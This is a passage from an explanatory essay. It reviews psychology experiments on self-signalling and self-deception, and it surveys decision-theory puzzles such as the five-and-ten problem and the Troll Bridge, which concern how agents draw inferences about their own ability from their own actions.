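Two people can also start with different beliefs. *Information Validates the Prior* proves that, under certain conditions, a person then expects more informative evidence to bring the other's estimate closer to her own. Suppose Anne puts the probability that she is strong at 0.8 and Bob puts it at 0.5. Strong people pass a certain test with probability 0.9 and weak people with probability 0.3. Bob's probability will be 0.75 if she passes and 0.125 if she fails. Anne thinks she has a 0.78 chance of passing, so she expects Bob's probability to rise to about 0.61 on average. She expects her own to stay at 0.8 on average. Taking the test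 may therefore be a sensible way for her to persuade Bob, even though she shouldn't expect it to make her more confident.

Other people may also correct a false reading. An employer who hires someone for her degree soon sees how well she works, and will stop paying extra for degrees that don't go with better work. A person who interprets her own acts may never face such a check. She can avoid tasks that would show whether she was right, and accurate predictions of her behaviour won't reveal that her theory of her motives is wrong. To check a conclusion about her strength, she needs a result that doesn't depend on how she explains her motives, such as whether she can lift a particular weight.

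## Experiments on people who signal to themselves

Models of self-signalling predict that people will give something up to get good news about themselves, even if the act that brings the news changes nothing else. Researchers have tested this mostly on students. An experiment can show that people act to get such news without showing that they believe it afterwards, and people may believe it even when it isn't true.

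### The cold-water test

In the best-known experiment, from Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it. Most lasted 30 or 40 seconds, according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). The students, who thought the study was about the medical side of athletics, also rode an exercise bike and heard a short lecture about two types of heart. Type I supposedly meant poor health and an early death, and Type II a long and healthy life. The researchers told half of the students that people with a Type II heart can stand cold water for longer after exercise, and told the other half that such people can stand it for less time. Then everyone put an arm back in the water.

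Most of the students changed their times in the direction that suggested a healthy heart. Those who thought endurance was a good sign kept their arms in longer, and those who thought it was a bad sign took them out sooner. Practice, numbness or a wish to look tough might explain why people lasted longer the second time, but not why the change depended on what they had heard about hearts.

Afterwards, 29 of the students denied deliberately changing their times and nine admitted it. Many of the nine did so only indirectly, by claiming that the water temperature had changed. PsyBlog reports that 60% of the deniers thought they had the healthy type of heart, compared with 20% of those who admitted trying. According to the Stanford University News Service, Tversky later told a colloquium that people have to deny to themselves that they influenced the test before they can infer that they are healthy.

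The evidence for Tversky's claim is weaker than the evidence that people shifted. If the percentages represent 17 of 29 students and two of nine, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The researchers also didn't decide who would deny trying, so students who already felt gloomy about their health may have been readier to admit that they had tried to improve the result.

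The test therefore gives good evidence that people act to get news about themselves, and some evidence that many of them believe that news. The news was worthless because the researchers had invented the two types of heart. Even if the two types had been real, a student who could change her time at will would have learned little from her time, because people with either type of heart could have done the same.

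Some of the students may have changed their times because they wanted the experimenters to think them healthy. Some may also have assumed from the start that their hearts were good, and so expected the water to feel milder or harsher the second time. Expectations can affect how much something hurts, so these students could have changed their times without wanting any news about their hearts. It is less likely that students thought cold water would improve their hearts, since the cover story described the heart condition as inborn, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) note in *Self-deception as self-signalling*.

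### Whether the deniers knew what they were doing

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers believed they hadn't tried to change their times and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that we don't need the second belief to explain what the students did. We need only assume that they wanted to be healthy and thought a change in their times would be a good sign. This could have led them to leave their arms in the water for longer without believing, at any level, that they were doing so on purpose.

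Mele compares these students to a woman called Ann, who wants her parents' love and thinks they would love her if she were a successful lawyer. She enrols in law school for this reason, but believes she is enrolling only because she wants to be a lawyer. She can be wrong about her motive without having a hidden correct belief about it. Mele accepts Quattrone and Tversky's suggestion that pain made this kind of mistake easier. Most people think they can't control their pain threshold, so a student could conclude that the change in her time couldn't have been deliberate.

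Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that something in the student must register both how long she would naturally have lasted and how long she is trying to last, because otherwise nothing could direct the change. They accept that she may be unaware of this, but think Mele's account requires too much of motivation, which would have to produce false evidence as well as bias how she interprets it.

The dispute bears on whether an agent could correct its own conclusion. If part of the student registers her natural limit, she has the information to discount the result, though she may be unable to access that information. If she has only a false belief about her motives, she would need other evidence, such as a record of her earlier times. By the time of the colloquium, Tversky described self-deception as more like a failure to pass on information than a direct contradiction between two beliefs. He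 compared the mind to a company whose accounting department doesn't tell the production department everything it needs to know.

### Mistaking a sign for a cause

Quattrone and Tversky also asked 315 undergraduates whether they would vote in an imaginary election. This account of the design relies on Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, archived student notes that come with a warning that they may contain errors. Two parties had four million supporters each, and another four million voters were independents. Some students read that the independents would decide the result, because supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win.

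One vote has the same effect on the count in both cases. But in the second case, a student's own decision to vote is evidence that people like her will also vote and that her party will therefore win. More students said they would vote in the second case.

The result fits the idea that people act to get good news, but the students may instead have been confused about causes. According to Wikisum, students in the second case were also more likely to think their vote would affect other supporters. Someone who believes this is voting to help bring about the result, not to receive news of it. The students also only said what they would do, which took no effort.

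Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, gave 40 people a version in which a fictitious computer program had predicted their choices. They used a program to make it clear that a choice couldn't change the earlier prediction. Even so, 26 people (65%) took only the closed box, and 14 took both.

EDT recommends taking one box, but Shafir and Tversky suggested another explanation for these people's choice, which is that people often fail to think through what they would do in each possible case. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by competing whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. Many subjects competed when they knew what the other player had done, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know. In the same way, the woman in the watch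 shop might keep her money if she knew whether she was rich or poor, but buy the watch if she didn't know.

Shafir and Tversky call this quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, without really believing that they can. If this is right, the choice shows that people sometimes behave as naive EDT recommends, but not that they value the news for its own sake. The experiment also shows nothing about what people believe about their abilities, because a person who takes one box learns about a prediction and a sum of money. The cold-water test is better evidence of self-signalling, because the students could learn about a lasting feature of themselves.

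### Judging one's own guesses

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec designed a task in which people repeatedly judged how well they had done but couldn't affect the answer. They showed 100 Korean characters to 85 Princeton students and asked whether each character looked more male or more female. They excluded anyone familiar with the characters. The correct answer was whatever most people in an earlier group had said, and each correct answer paid two cents.

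In the second phase, the students saw the same characters in a different order. They guessed whether each one would look male or female before it appeared, then classified it again after seeing it. Each correct guess or classification paid two cents, and the students learned their totals only at the end. Because the order was random, their guesses could be no better than chance.

Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that she called female in the first phase. If she now calls it male, she can think that her guess was right. But the earlier group has already determined whether it was, so changing her classification can't make her guess correct and may lose her two cents. The researchers varied this temptation with a 40-dollar bonus for the three best performers, which rewarded accurate classifications in one group and accurate guesses in the other.

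| What happened in the second phase | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The guess matched the student's first classification, and she confirmed it | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| The guess contradicted her first classification, but she confirmed it | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| The guess matched her first classification, but she rejected it | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| The guess contradicted her first classification, and she rejected it | 27.8% | 24.3% |

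Mijović-Prelec and Prelec treat the second row as possible self-deception. Some of these answers must be ordinary changes of mind, so they compare the second row with the third, where students changed their minds against their own guesses. The gap between the two rows was 6.6 percentage points when the bonus was for classifying and 14.8 when it was for guessing. They found statistically significant self-deception in 53% of individual students in the first group and 73% in the second.

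Their model also explains why a student might confirm a guess without believing it. Suppose a correct guess is worth *a* to her, a correct classification is worth *c*, and deep down she is sure her guess was wrong. By confirming it, she gives up *c*. If she always confirms, she learns nothing from doing so, and her belief that she guessed correctly stays at 1/2. Rejecting the guess would reduce that belief to zero. She therefore confirms if λ × *a* × 1/2 is greater than *c*, where λ is the weight she gives to good news. This requires λ to be above 2 if *a* and *c* are equal, but only above 1/2 if the bonus makes a correct guess worth four times as much as a correct classification.

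### When people stop believing the good news

The students also rated their confidence in each classification on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with those from the first phase to see whether confirming a guess had made people more confident. It had for the 20 students with moderate self-deception, who confirmed about 63% of their guesses. The 30 students with the strongest self-deception confirmed 76%, but doing so did not clearly raise their confidence. Their confidence fell somewhat when they admitted that a guess was wrong.

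Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think that the second group was more aware of what it was doing. A person can believe that she guessed slightly better than chance, but not that she was right three times out of four. On this view, the first group took its own acts at face value, while the second allowed for its wish for good news. The researchers didn't measure awareness directly but inferred it from the confidence ratings. The students with the strongest self-deception also confirmed their guesses unusually fast, which suggests that they weren't searching each character for signs that they had been right.

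If we assume that a student's first classification was her honest opinion, we can also use the table to calculate how often her later answers agreed with it, which the researchers don't do. The guesses she confirmed matched that opinion 70% of the time when the bonus was for classifying and 65% when it was for guessing. The guesses she rejected matched it 30% and 26% of the time, respectively. A stronger wish for good news therefore made a confirmation less informative and a rejection slightly more informative, as the self-signalling model predicts.

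The self-deception cost students a little money. Those who deceived themselves most classified 66.2% of the characters correctly in the first phase and 62.8% in the second. At two cents per correct classification, the difference came to about seven cents per student, plus any reduction in their chance of a bonus. The experiment shows only that people will give up a small amount of money for good news.

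A dislike of admitting mistakes or a wish to look consistent to the experimenter could explain why students in both groups confirmed too many guesses, but neither easily explains why they did it more when the bonus was for guessing. Some students may have mistakenly thought that the computer would check each guess against their own classification, so that confirming a guess would help them earn the bonus. This contradicted the instructions, but nobody received feedback that would have corrected the mistake.

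### Promises that may never cost anything

If people act to get news about themselves, they should be more willing to do so when the act demands less of them. Prelec made this point about resolutions that may never take effect, in his account of self-signalling with Bodner. Bodner had tested it with charitable pledges in a 1995 dissertation, and people were more generous when they were less likely to have to pay. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite the work as evidence that people adjust their pledges in ways that reflect well on them.

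To see why the chance of paying matters, suppose a woman is deciding whether to pledge 10 dollars or 50. Counting both the good the money would do and what she would lose, paying 50 would leave her 6 units worse off than paying 10. But pledging 50 lets her think of herself as generous, which is worth 1 unit to her. If she is certain to pay, she loses 5 units overall by pledging 50, so she pledges 10. If she has only a one in ten chance of paying, she loses 0.6 units on average and gains 1, so she pledges 50 and is 0.4 units better off.

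If she cared only about what happened to the money, the chance of having to pay wouldn't affect her pledge. A lower chance would reduce the expected good and the expected cost of each pledge in the same proportion, so the best pledge at a high probability would also be best at a low one. If her pledge does change with the probability, that suggests a motive that doesn't depend on the money changing hands. She may want to think well of herself, or she may want the experimenter, who sees the pledge whether or not she pays, to think well of her.

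The cheap pledge is also weaker evidence of generosity than a real gift, just as volunteering for a feat that may never happen is weaker evidence of strength than performing it. Bodner's result is therefore evidence about why people make pledges, but it doesn't show that pledges accurately indicate what people would give. Someone ignores the difference in cost if she thinks as well of herself for a pledge she will probably never pay as for a real gift.

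In unpublished work described by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, Dhar and Wertenbroch tested another way of changing what a choice reveals. They offered people virtuous foods, such as apples and organic pasta, and tempting ones, such as cookies and steak. People would pay relatively more for a virtuous food when the alternatives included tempting ones, and relatively more for a tempting food when there was no virtuous alternative. A choice shows self-control, or a lack of it, only when both kinds of food are available.

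The pattern suggests that people care about what a choice reveals as well as about the food. But it doesn't show that they changed their opinion of themselves afterwards, or that choosing one apple is good evidence of self-control. Some participants may have wanted to look disciplined to the researchers.

### Vague results and denied effort

Later experiments examined how people can act to get good news about themselves and still believe it. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, asked people to track dots as quickly as they could. They told some participants that speed indicated above-average intelligence and others that it indicated below-average intelligence. In four experiments, people deceived themselves only when the feedback was vague rather than precise. How much the feedback revealed about intelligence made no difference.

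Sloman and colleagues explain this by distinguishing interventions from observations. If a person deliberately speeds up, she has intervened, so her speed is weaker evidence of her intelligence. If she thinks she has only observed her natural speed, she can take it as evidence. Vague feedback lets her treat an intervention as an observation. The same distinction separates CDT from EDT in a causal graph, but here the person misapplies it when interpreting an action she has already taken.

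The experiments bear more directly on capability than the cold-water test does, because the participants thought they were learning about their intelligence. They support the claim that people act to get good news about themselves, and suggest how people manage to believe that news. They don't show that speed at tracking dots reveals intelligence. The participants may also have wanted to look intelligent to the researchers, although it isn't obvious why that wish would disappear when the feedback became precise.

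Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, studied what people say about their effort. In the first experiment, women believed their tolerance of pain was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. They changed their tolerance to get a favourable result, but claimed the opposite when they judged their effort. The same pattern appeared when people searched for hidden pictures and thought their performance indicated self-control.

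In Fernbach and colleagues' account, a person is unsure how much of her behaviour she chose and how much came from factors she can't control, so she can give more weight to whichever explanation flatters her. Someone who wants to think she has a high natural tolerance for pain has a reason to underestimate how hard she tried. Koriat's students also judged themselves differently depending on whether they attributed their effort to the task or to their own choice, but they had no comparable reason to mistake its cause.

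The need for an excuse also appears in experiments on cheating. Von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin, in *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, first identified people who rated a task at which they had succeeded as more important than one at which they had failed. These people cheated on mathematics problems, but only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional. A questionnaire meant to measure self-deception didn't predict who would do this, so asking people whether they deceive themselves may not reveal much. The results fit a wish to protect one's self-image, but an excuse would also be useful if the experimenter noticed the cheating.

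### Taking credit for borrowed answers

Chance and colleagues (2011) tested more directly whether people believe flattering evidence of ability. They gave some participants an answer key with a test, and these participants scored well. The participants then predicted their scores on a second test without a key. Their predictions were higher than a control group's and higher than the scores they went on to get.

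A person who knows she had the answers should give herself little credit for a high score, because less able people who had them would also have scored well. The participants seem to have given themselves too much credit.

In one of the experiments, the researchers paid people for accurate predictions. Boasting to impress the researchers would have cost participants money, so the inflated predictions are fairly good evidence of what they believed. Comparing the predictions with the results of the second test also gives clear evidence that the news was false. The experiments are weaker evidence that people act in order to get such news, because a participant may have looked at the answers simply to do well on the first test and only afterwards taken the score as a sign of ability.

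### Paying to keep one's ability uncertain

People sometimes accept a disadvantage to avoid learning about their ability. Berglas and Jones (1978), in *Drug Choice as a Self-Handicapping Strategy in Response to Noncontingent Success*, gave some students solvable problems and others insoluble ones, then told both groups that they had done very well. The students with insoluble problems had little idea how they had succeeded and little reason to expect to do it again.

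Before a second test, the students could choose between a drug said to improve their performance and one said to impair it. Men who had received insoluble problems were more likely to choose the impairing drug than men who had received soluble ones. This pattern didn't appear reliably among women. The impairing drug should make failure more likely, but it also gives a student something other than low ability to blame.

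Suppose an able student would pass with probability 0.9 and a less able one with probability 0.3. If a student who thinks she is equally likely to be either fails, her estimate of the probability that she is able falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Now suppose the drug reduces the two chances of passing to 0.4 and 0.1. If she takes it, her estimate falls only to 0.4 if she fails and rises to 0.8 if she passes. The drug limits how much failing lowers her estimate, but it also reduces her overall chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.25.

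This works only if she ignores what her choice of drug reveals. Suppose less able students choose the impairing drug with probability 0.6 and able students with probability 0.2. Choosing it should lower her estimate of the probability that she is able from 0.50 to 0.25 before she takes the test. If she then fails, her estimate should be 0.18, compared with 0.22 if she had refused the drug and failed. In this example, the excuse would leave her with a lower opinion of her ability after failing, if she interpreted both her choice and her failure correctly.

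Berglas and Jones showed that some people accept a handicap when their success seems insecure. They didn't show that the handicap gives people an accurate view of their ability, and the choice of drug alone can't show whether people believe their own excuse. The students may have cared more about the experimenter's opinion of them than their own. In *An Impression Management Interpretation of the Self-Handicapping Strategy*, Kolditz and Arkin (1982) found that people handicapped themselves in public but almost never in private. This is hard to explain if they mainly wanted to protect their opinion of themselves, since they would know about a failure even in private.

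## Arguing from "I am paying for this" to "I can do this"

A climber who is cold, tired and halfway up a mountain may reassure herself by reasoning that she pays a high cost only when she can succeed, and she is paying one now, so she can succeed. The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if both premises are. Whether it should reassure her depends on how she knows the premises.

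### The two premises

Most people could honestly say that they pay a high cost only when they *think* they can succeed. If the climber means only this, she can conclude only that she thinks she can succeed, which she presumably knew already. To conclude that she can succeed, she needs a reason to trust her opinion, and acting on it doesn't give her one.

Even this weaker claim is often false, because it can be sensible to attempt something that will probably fail. If an attempt costs c and success is worth b, the attempt is worthwhile when the probability of success is above c/b. For a prize worth 100, this threshold is 0.1 if the attempt costs 10 and 0.8 if it costs 80. An agent therefore can't infer much about its confidence from a large cost until it compares that cost with what it hopes to gain.

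The climber could instead rely on her record. Suppose she has inspected 40 routes, attempted the 20 that looked feasible, and climbed 16 of those. She would have climbed only 4 of the other 20. So when she attempts a route, she has a 0.8 chance of climbing it. But she has this record because she turned down half the routes. If she starts attempting routes because her attempts usually succeed, she will attempt all 40 and climb 20, so her chance will fall to 0.5.

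The premise that the climber is paying a high cost also becomes true only once she has started to pay. If she uses it to decide whether to set out, she has to assume that she will set out, which is the decision it is supposed to support. Halfway up, she has paid only part of the cost, and many people who will fail have paid that much too. If nine in ten able climbers get this far, and so do six in ten of those who can't reach the top, getting this far raises the probability that she is able from 0.5 to only 0.6.

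### When the act adds nothing

Suppose an agent attempts a task whenever its credence in success, meaning the probability it assigns to success, is above 0.5. It knows that it follows this rule and that its credence is 0.6. It will therefore make the attempt whether or not it can succeed, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(can succeed | attempt) = (1 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.6

The agent learns nothing from its attempt about whether it will succeed, because it already knows its own credence and the attempt adds no further evidence. A friend who doesn't know the agent's credence can still learn something. Suppose she thinks that credence is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and trusts it to be accurate. Before she sees the attempt, her own probability of success is 0.5. Afterwards she knows the agent's credence is 0.6 or 0.8, so hers rises to 0.7.

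The friend is now more confident than the agent, but the agent shouldn't adopt her figure, because it knows that its own credence isn't 0.8. It would make a worse mistake if it updated on its own attempt as she does. For her, the attempt is 7/3 times as likely if the agent can succeed as if it can't. Applying this ratio to the agent's own credence of 0.6 would raise it to 0.78. Applying it again each time the agent renewed its decision to continue would raise it to 0.89 and then 0.95, although the agent had received no new information.

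### When a hidden subsystem makes the choice

The agent can learn from its act if something other than its known credence produces the act. Suppose the agent's conscious credence is still 0.6, but a hidden subsystem decides whether to start. Like the "gut" in Prelec and Bodner's model, the subsystem has information that the conscious part lacks, perhaps about the condition of the agent's muscles. The agent's inference then depends on how often the subsystem starts when the agent can't succeed, and how often it fails to start when the agent can.

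| Chance of starting if the agent can succeed | Chance of starting if it can't | Credence after starting | Credence after holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the subsystem is very cautious, as in the fourth row, starting is almost proof of ability, but holding back is only weak evidence of inability. If it is eager, as in the third row, holding back is more informative than starting. In the last row, the subsystem starts equally often whether or not the agent can do the task, so the agent learns nothing from the choice.

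These figures assume that the subsystem responds to ability and not to desire. Suppose the agent wants to reach the top so badly that, half of the time, the subsystem in the first row starts regardless of ability. Its starting would then raise the agent's credence only to 0.70. The figures also assume that the subsystem provides new information. If the agent arrived at 0.6 by noticing how its muscles felt, and the subsystem responds to the same feeling, the agent would be counting that feeling twice.

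The evidence in these cases comes from the subsystem's choice, so the agent can't produce it by overruling the subsystem. If the agent in the first row feels a strong reluctance to start, its credence should fall to 0.16 and stay there even if it forces itself to start.

An agent may also find that it is paying for something it believes it can't do. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) discusses a similar conflict in an agent's beliefs. An AI agent correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw, and a reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning, which is higher-order evidence (evidence about its own reliability), but still believes the flaw exists. Agolli argues that this can be a sign of competence if the process that maintains the belief responds to signs of good reasoning that the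 agent's self-assessment can't use.

Agolli also points out that a self-assessment can be reliable in general but unreliable when it conflicts with the rest of the agent. The paper is about beliefs, but the point also applies to acts. Suppose an agent can do half of all tasks, and its self-assessment is right about 80% of tasks. The subsystem in the first row of the table independently decides whether to start. When the self-assessment is negative but the subsystem starts anyway, the probability that the agent can succeed is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or 0.53, so the self-assessment is right in only 47% of these cases.

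An agent's impulses aren't always wiser than its judgement. Agolli notes that an agent may equally keep a conclusion because it has overlooked a mistake that its self-assessment caught, and this looks the same to the agent as a case where the self-assessment is wrong. A negative assessment can still be a reason to check further or delay acting. The climber could try a short, hard section near the ground before committing to the rest.

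The climber also can't use her argument to dismiss a warning about her judgement. If a doctor tells her that altitude makes people overestimate what they can do, she has a reason to doubt that she attempts only what she can climb. She can't then rely on that premise to argue that her attempting this climb shows the altitude hasn't affected her. Epistemologists call this kind of argument bootstrapping. As Agolli describes it, a reasoner could use it to dismiss every warning about her reliability.

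### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that understands its own decision procedure may be able to predict its choice before making it. That prediction causes trouble when the agent considers the options it won't take. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten, but a program that reasons about itself can end up taking the five.

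The program has access to its own code and searches at length for proofs about what it would get. If it proves that one bill would get it more than the other, it takes that one. Otherwise it takes the ten by default. The trouble is that in formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true only because the program doesn't take the ten.

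Löb's theorem turns this empty truth into a bad decision. The theorem concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a proof of some statement P would make P true, then it can prove P. With □ standing for "the system can prove that", the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement "if I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing". The program can reason as follows:

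1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. My search will find it, and I will take the five, because five dollars is more than nothing.
3. I will then get five dollars, so the first half of P is true.
4. I won't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
5. A proof of P would therefore make P true.

By Löb's theorem, the program can now prove P without the supposition in step 1. It finds the proof and takes the five. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, and notes that the program can't correct the mistake by thinking for longer. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

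The result depends on the program's design. If it looks for short proofs first and acts on whatever it finds, it takes the ten, because it can easily prove what each bill is worth. But if the consequences of each action are harder to work out, the spurious proof may be shorter than the genuine one.

People don't seem to have this problem with money. *Embedded Agency* points out that someone who knows she will take the ten might think she would have to be blind to take the five, but this strange thought is harmless because she still makes the right choice. A similar mistake about ability is easier to imagine. If someone never tries to swim across a bay, "if I try, I will drown" and "if I try, I will get across" are both true in the logician's sense, so neither tells her how well she swims.

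An agent that learns from experience can make the same mistake. Scott Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that gets its probabilities from an imaginary betting market. Suppose the richest trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. The agent believes the market and takes the five. The market then cancels all bets about what would happen if the agent took the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time. A person's belief that they would fail at something can survive in the same way if they never try it and so never see the belief refuted.

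### The cosmic ray problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) shows that it isn't enough for the agent to be a little less sure of what it will do. Suppose an agent can take 1 dollar or 100 dollars, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If it learns that this has happened, it will have to pay 1,000 dollars for a hospital check-up.

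Suppose the agent follows EDT and believes that it almost always takes the 1 dollar. If it took the 100 dollars, the best explanation would be that a cosmic ray had hit it, and after paying for the check-up it would be 900 dollars worse off. It therefore takes the 1 dollar. Its fear is accurate, because it takes the 100 dollars only when a ray has hit it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an earlier version in which the agent would pay a significant sum to have itself reset if it found itself taking the best action.

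When rays are rare, the agent falls into this trap only if it is extremely sure that it would normally take the 1 dollar. Taking the 100 looks worse than taking the 1 only if the probability of a ray, given that the agent takes the 100, is above about 0.099. If one agent in a million is hit, the agent must therefore think there is less than about a nine in a million chance that it would take the 100 without being hit. But if one agent in a hundred is hit, being about 92% sure that it would normally take the 1 is enough to trap it. The trap is therefore more dangerous for an agent that has good reason to doubt its own soundness.

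CDT recommends taking the 100 dollars, because taking them doesn't cause a cosmic ray. The action may still be evidence of damage. If the agent has always taken the 1 dollar and now finds itself holding 100 for no reason it can identify, it should probably get checked. Its only mistake was to treat the damage as a consequence of choosing the 100 dollars.

*Functional Decision Theory* shows how an unusual expense can suggest the opposite of what the climber hopes, though it doesn't connect the case with ability. A careful saver who finds that she has spent a fortune may have more money than she realised, or she may be unwell. If she rejects every large purchase because she thinks "I would have to be mad to spend that much", she will never learn which purchases would have been sensible.

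### The Troll Bridge

In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, the agent's suspicion of itself becomes a certainty. Demski credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and not crossing 0.

In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Crossing counts as having a bad reason only if these axioms are inconsistent, which means that they can be used to prove a contradiction. Almost all mathematicians believe they are consistent, so the bridge should be safe. The agent works out the best result it can prove for each option, and crosses only if crossing comes out better. This design avoids the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. But the agent can now reason:

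1. Suppose I cross.
2. Suppose also that I can prove that crossing gives −10.
3. I cross only if I have proved that crossing gives something better than −10.
4. I would then have proved two different results for the same act, so my axioms are inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does give −10.
6. So a proof that crossing gives −10 would make it true that crossing gives −10.

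By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove without the supposition in step 2 that crossing gives −10. It can also prove that staying gives 0, so it never crosses.

A commenter on the post gives a shorter version. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore proved that its own reasoning is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so crossing would show that the agent's reasoning is inconsistent.

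Demski doesn't blame this agent for staying where it is, because it acts only on what it can prove, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But Demski finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it should only be unsure.

In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent also refuses to cross, even though weighing the probabilities should favor crossing. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is inconsistent, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The agent follows a "chicken rule", under which it immediately takes any action that it is certain it won't take. The rule is meant to prevent spurious proofs by making sure the agent can't predict its own choice. But if the agent crosses because of this rule, the troll blows up the bridge, and this lets the agent construct a similar proof that crossing would be a disaster. It refuses to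 cross even if being blown up would be only 0.000001 worse than not crossing, because it treats the explosion as certain if it crosses.

Experience may not help either. In another version, the agent learns from repeated crossings and sometimes tries an option at random. It may cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, but it stops crossing once it finds the proof.

The same commenter thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane when put in ordinary words. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player has to work out what a move would lead to before she can tell whether it is mad. If she first assumes that she would have to be mad to make it, and so would play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move only because she was never going to make it. Demski uses the Troll Bridge to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently, and doesn't claim that such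 situations are common.

The agent at the bridge reverses the climber's argument. The climber concludes that she can do something because she is doing it, while the agent concludes that it would fail because it would have to be defective to try. Someone might likewise refuse to apply for a demanding job because she thinks that only a deluded person with her record would apply, and that deluded people do badly in such jobs. She may be right about her record, but she has never considered how well she would do the work.

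### Repairs and what they cost

One proposed repair is to force the agent to explore by occasionally taking each available action at random. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would sometimes take the ten, and the trader who had bet against it would lose money. Garrabrant shows that the agent then learns to take the ten nearly all the time.

Forced exploration also helps an agent judge its own ability. If the agent flips a coin to decide whether to lift a heavy weight, the attempt is no evidence that it is strong or weak, so the agent learns only from whether the weight moves.

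But random actions can be disastrous. Someone who tests whether she can swim by jumping into the sea at random could drown. As Demski says in a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, an agent that sometimes acts at random would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. If it had a one in 1,000 chance of pressing the button at each decision, it would have a 63% chance of pressing it within 1,000 decisions.

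An action taken at random may also have different results from the same action taken deliberately. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't predict it or would dismiss it as an anomaly. But if the applicant concluded from this that stealing is profitable and made it her policy, the interviewer would see that she couldn't be trusted. Someone who attempts a marathon because of a coin toss learns how far she can run without training, which may be much less than she could manage if she had decided months earlier to run it. In the Troll Bridge problem, the troll can treat random exploration as another bad reason for crossing.

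Demski prefers agents to experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. Such an agent avoids the button, but if it wrongly believes that trying an action would be catastrophic, it will never try it and may never correct the belief.

Another approach is to change how the agent reasons about itself. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes a repair that keeps the agent's own code out of its proofs, so the agent can't use a prediction of its choice to dismiss the alternative. The commenter thinks this works by restoring the barrier between the agent and the world that researchers had wanted to remove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes weaker logics of knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem assumes, among other things, that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs and knows what it believes. A logic that avoids the theorem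 must drop or weaken at least one of its assumptions.

An agent could also respect proofs less strictly when it assigns probabilities. Demski finds this unsatisfying, because improving the agent's reasoning would then make its decisions worse.

The simplest way to get the agent across the bridge is to have it judge each act by its consequences, as CDT does, and ignore what performing the act would prove about the agent. But the agent then needs to know what would follow from an act that its own code rules out, and there is no accepted theory of how to work this out. Demski also argues that if an agent's estimate of what an act would lead to differs from its estimate of what happens given that it performs the act, someone could offer it a set of bets that is sure to lose it money. He suggests that the two estimates should agree in real situations but may differ inside a hypothetical argument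 like the one about the bridge. He thinks this would solve the problem, though he hadn't yet constructed a theory that allows it.

### Beliefs about ability that make themselves true

In all these cases, the agent's ability is the same whatever it believes. But confidence sometimes affects performance. A woman who hesitates before jumping over a stream is more likely to fall in, so her belief that she will fall can help cause the fall.

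The post *FixDT* describes "fixed-point decision theory", a decision theory for beliefs of this kind. The agent starts with a function f that gives the actual probability of an event for each credence p the agent might have in it. The agent has to settle on a fixed point, which is a credence that is accurate once the agent holds it, so that p = f(p). If there are several fixed points, the agent should choose the one with the best expected results.

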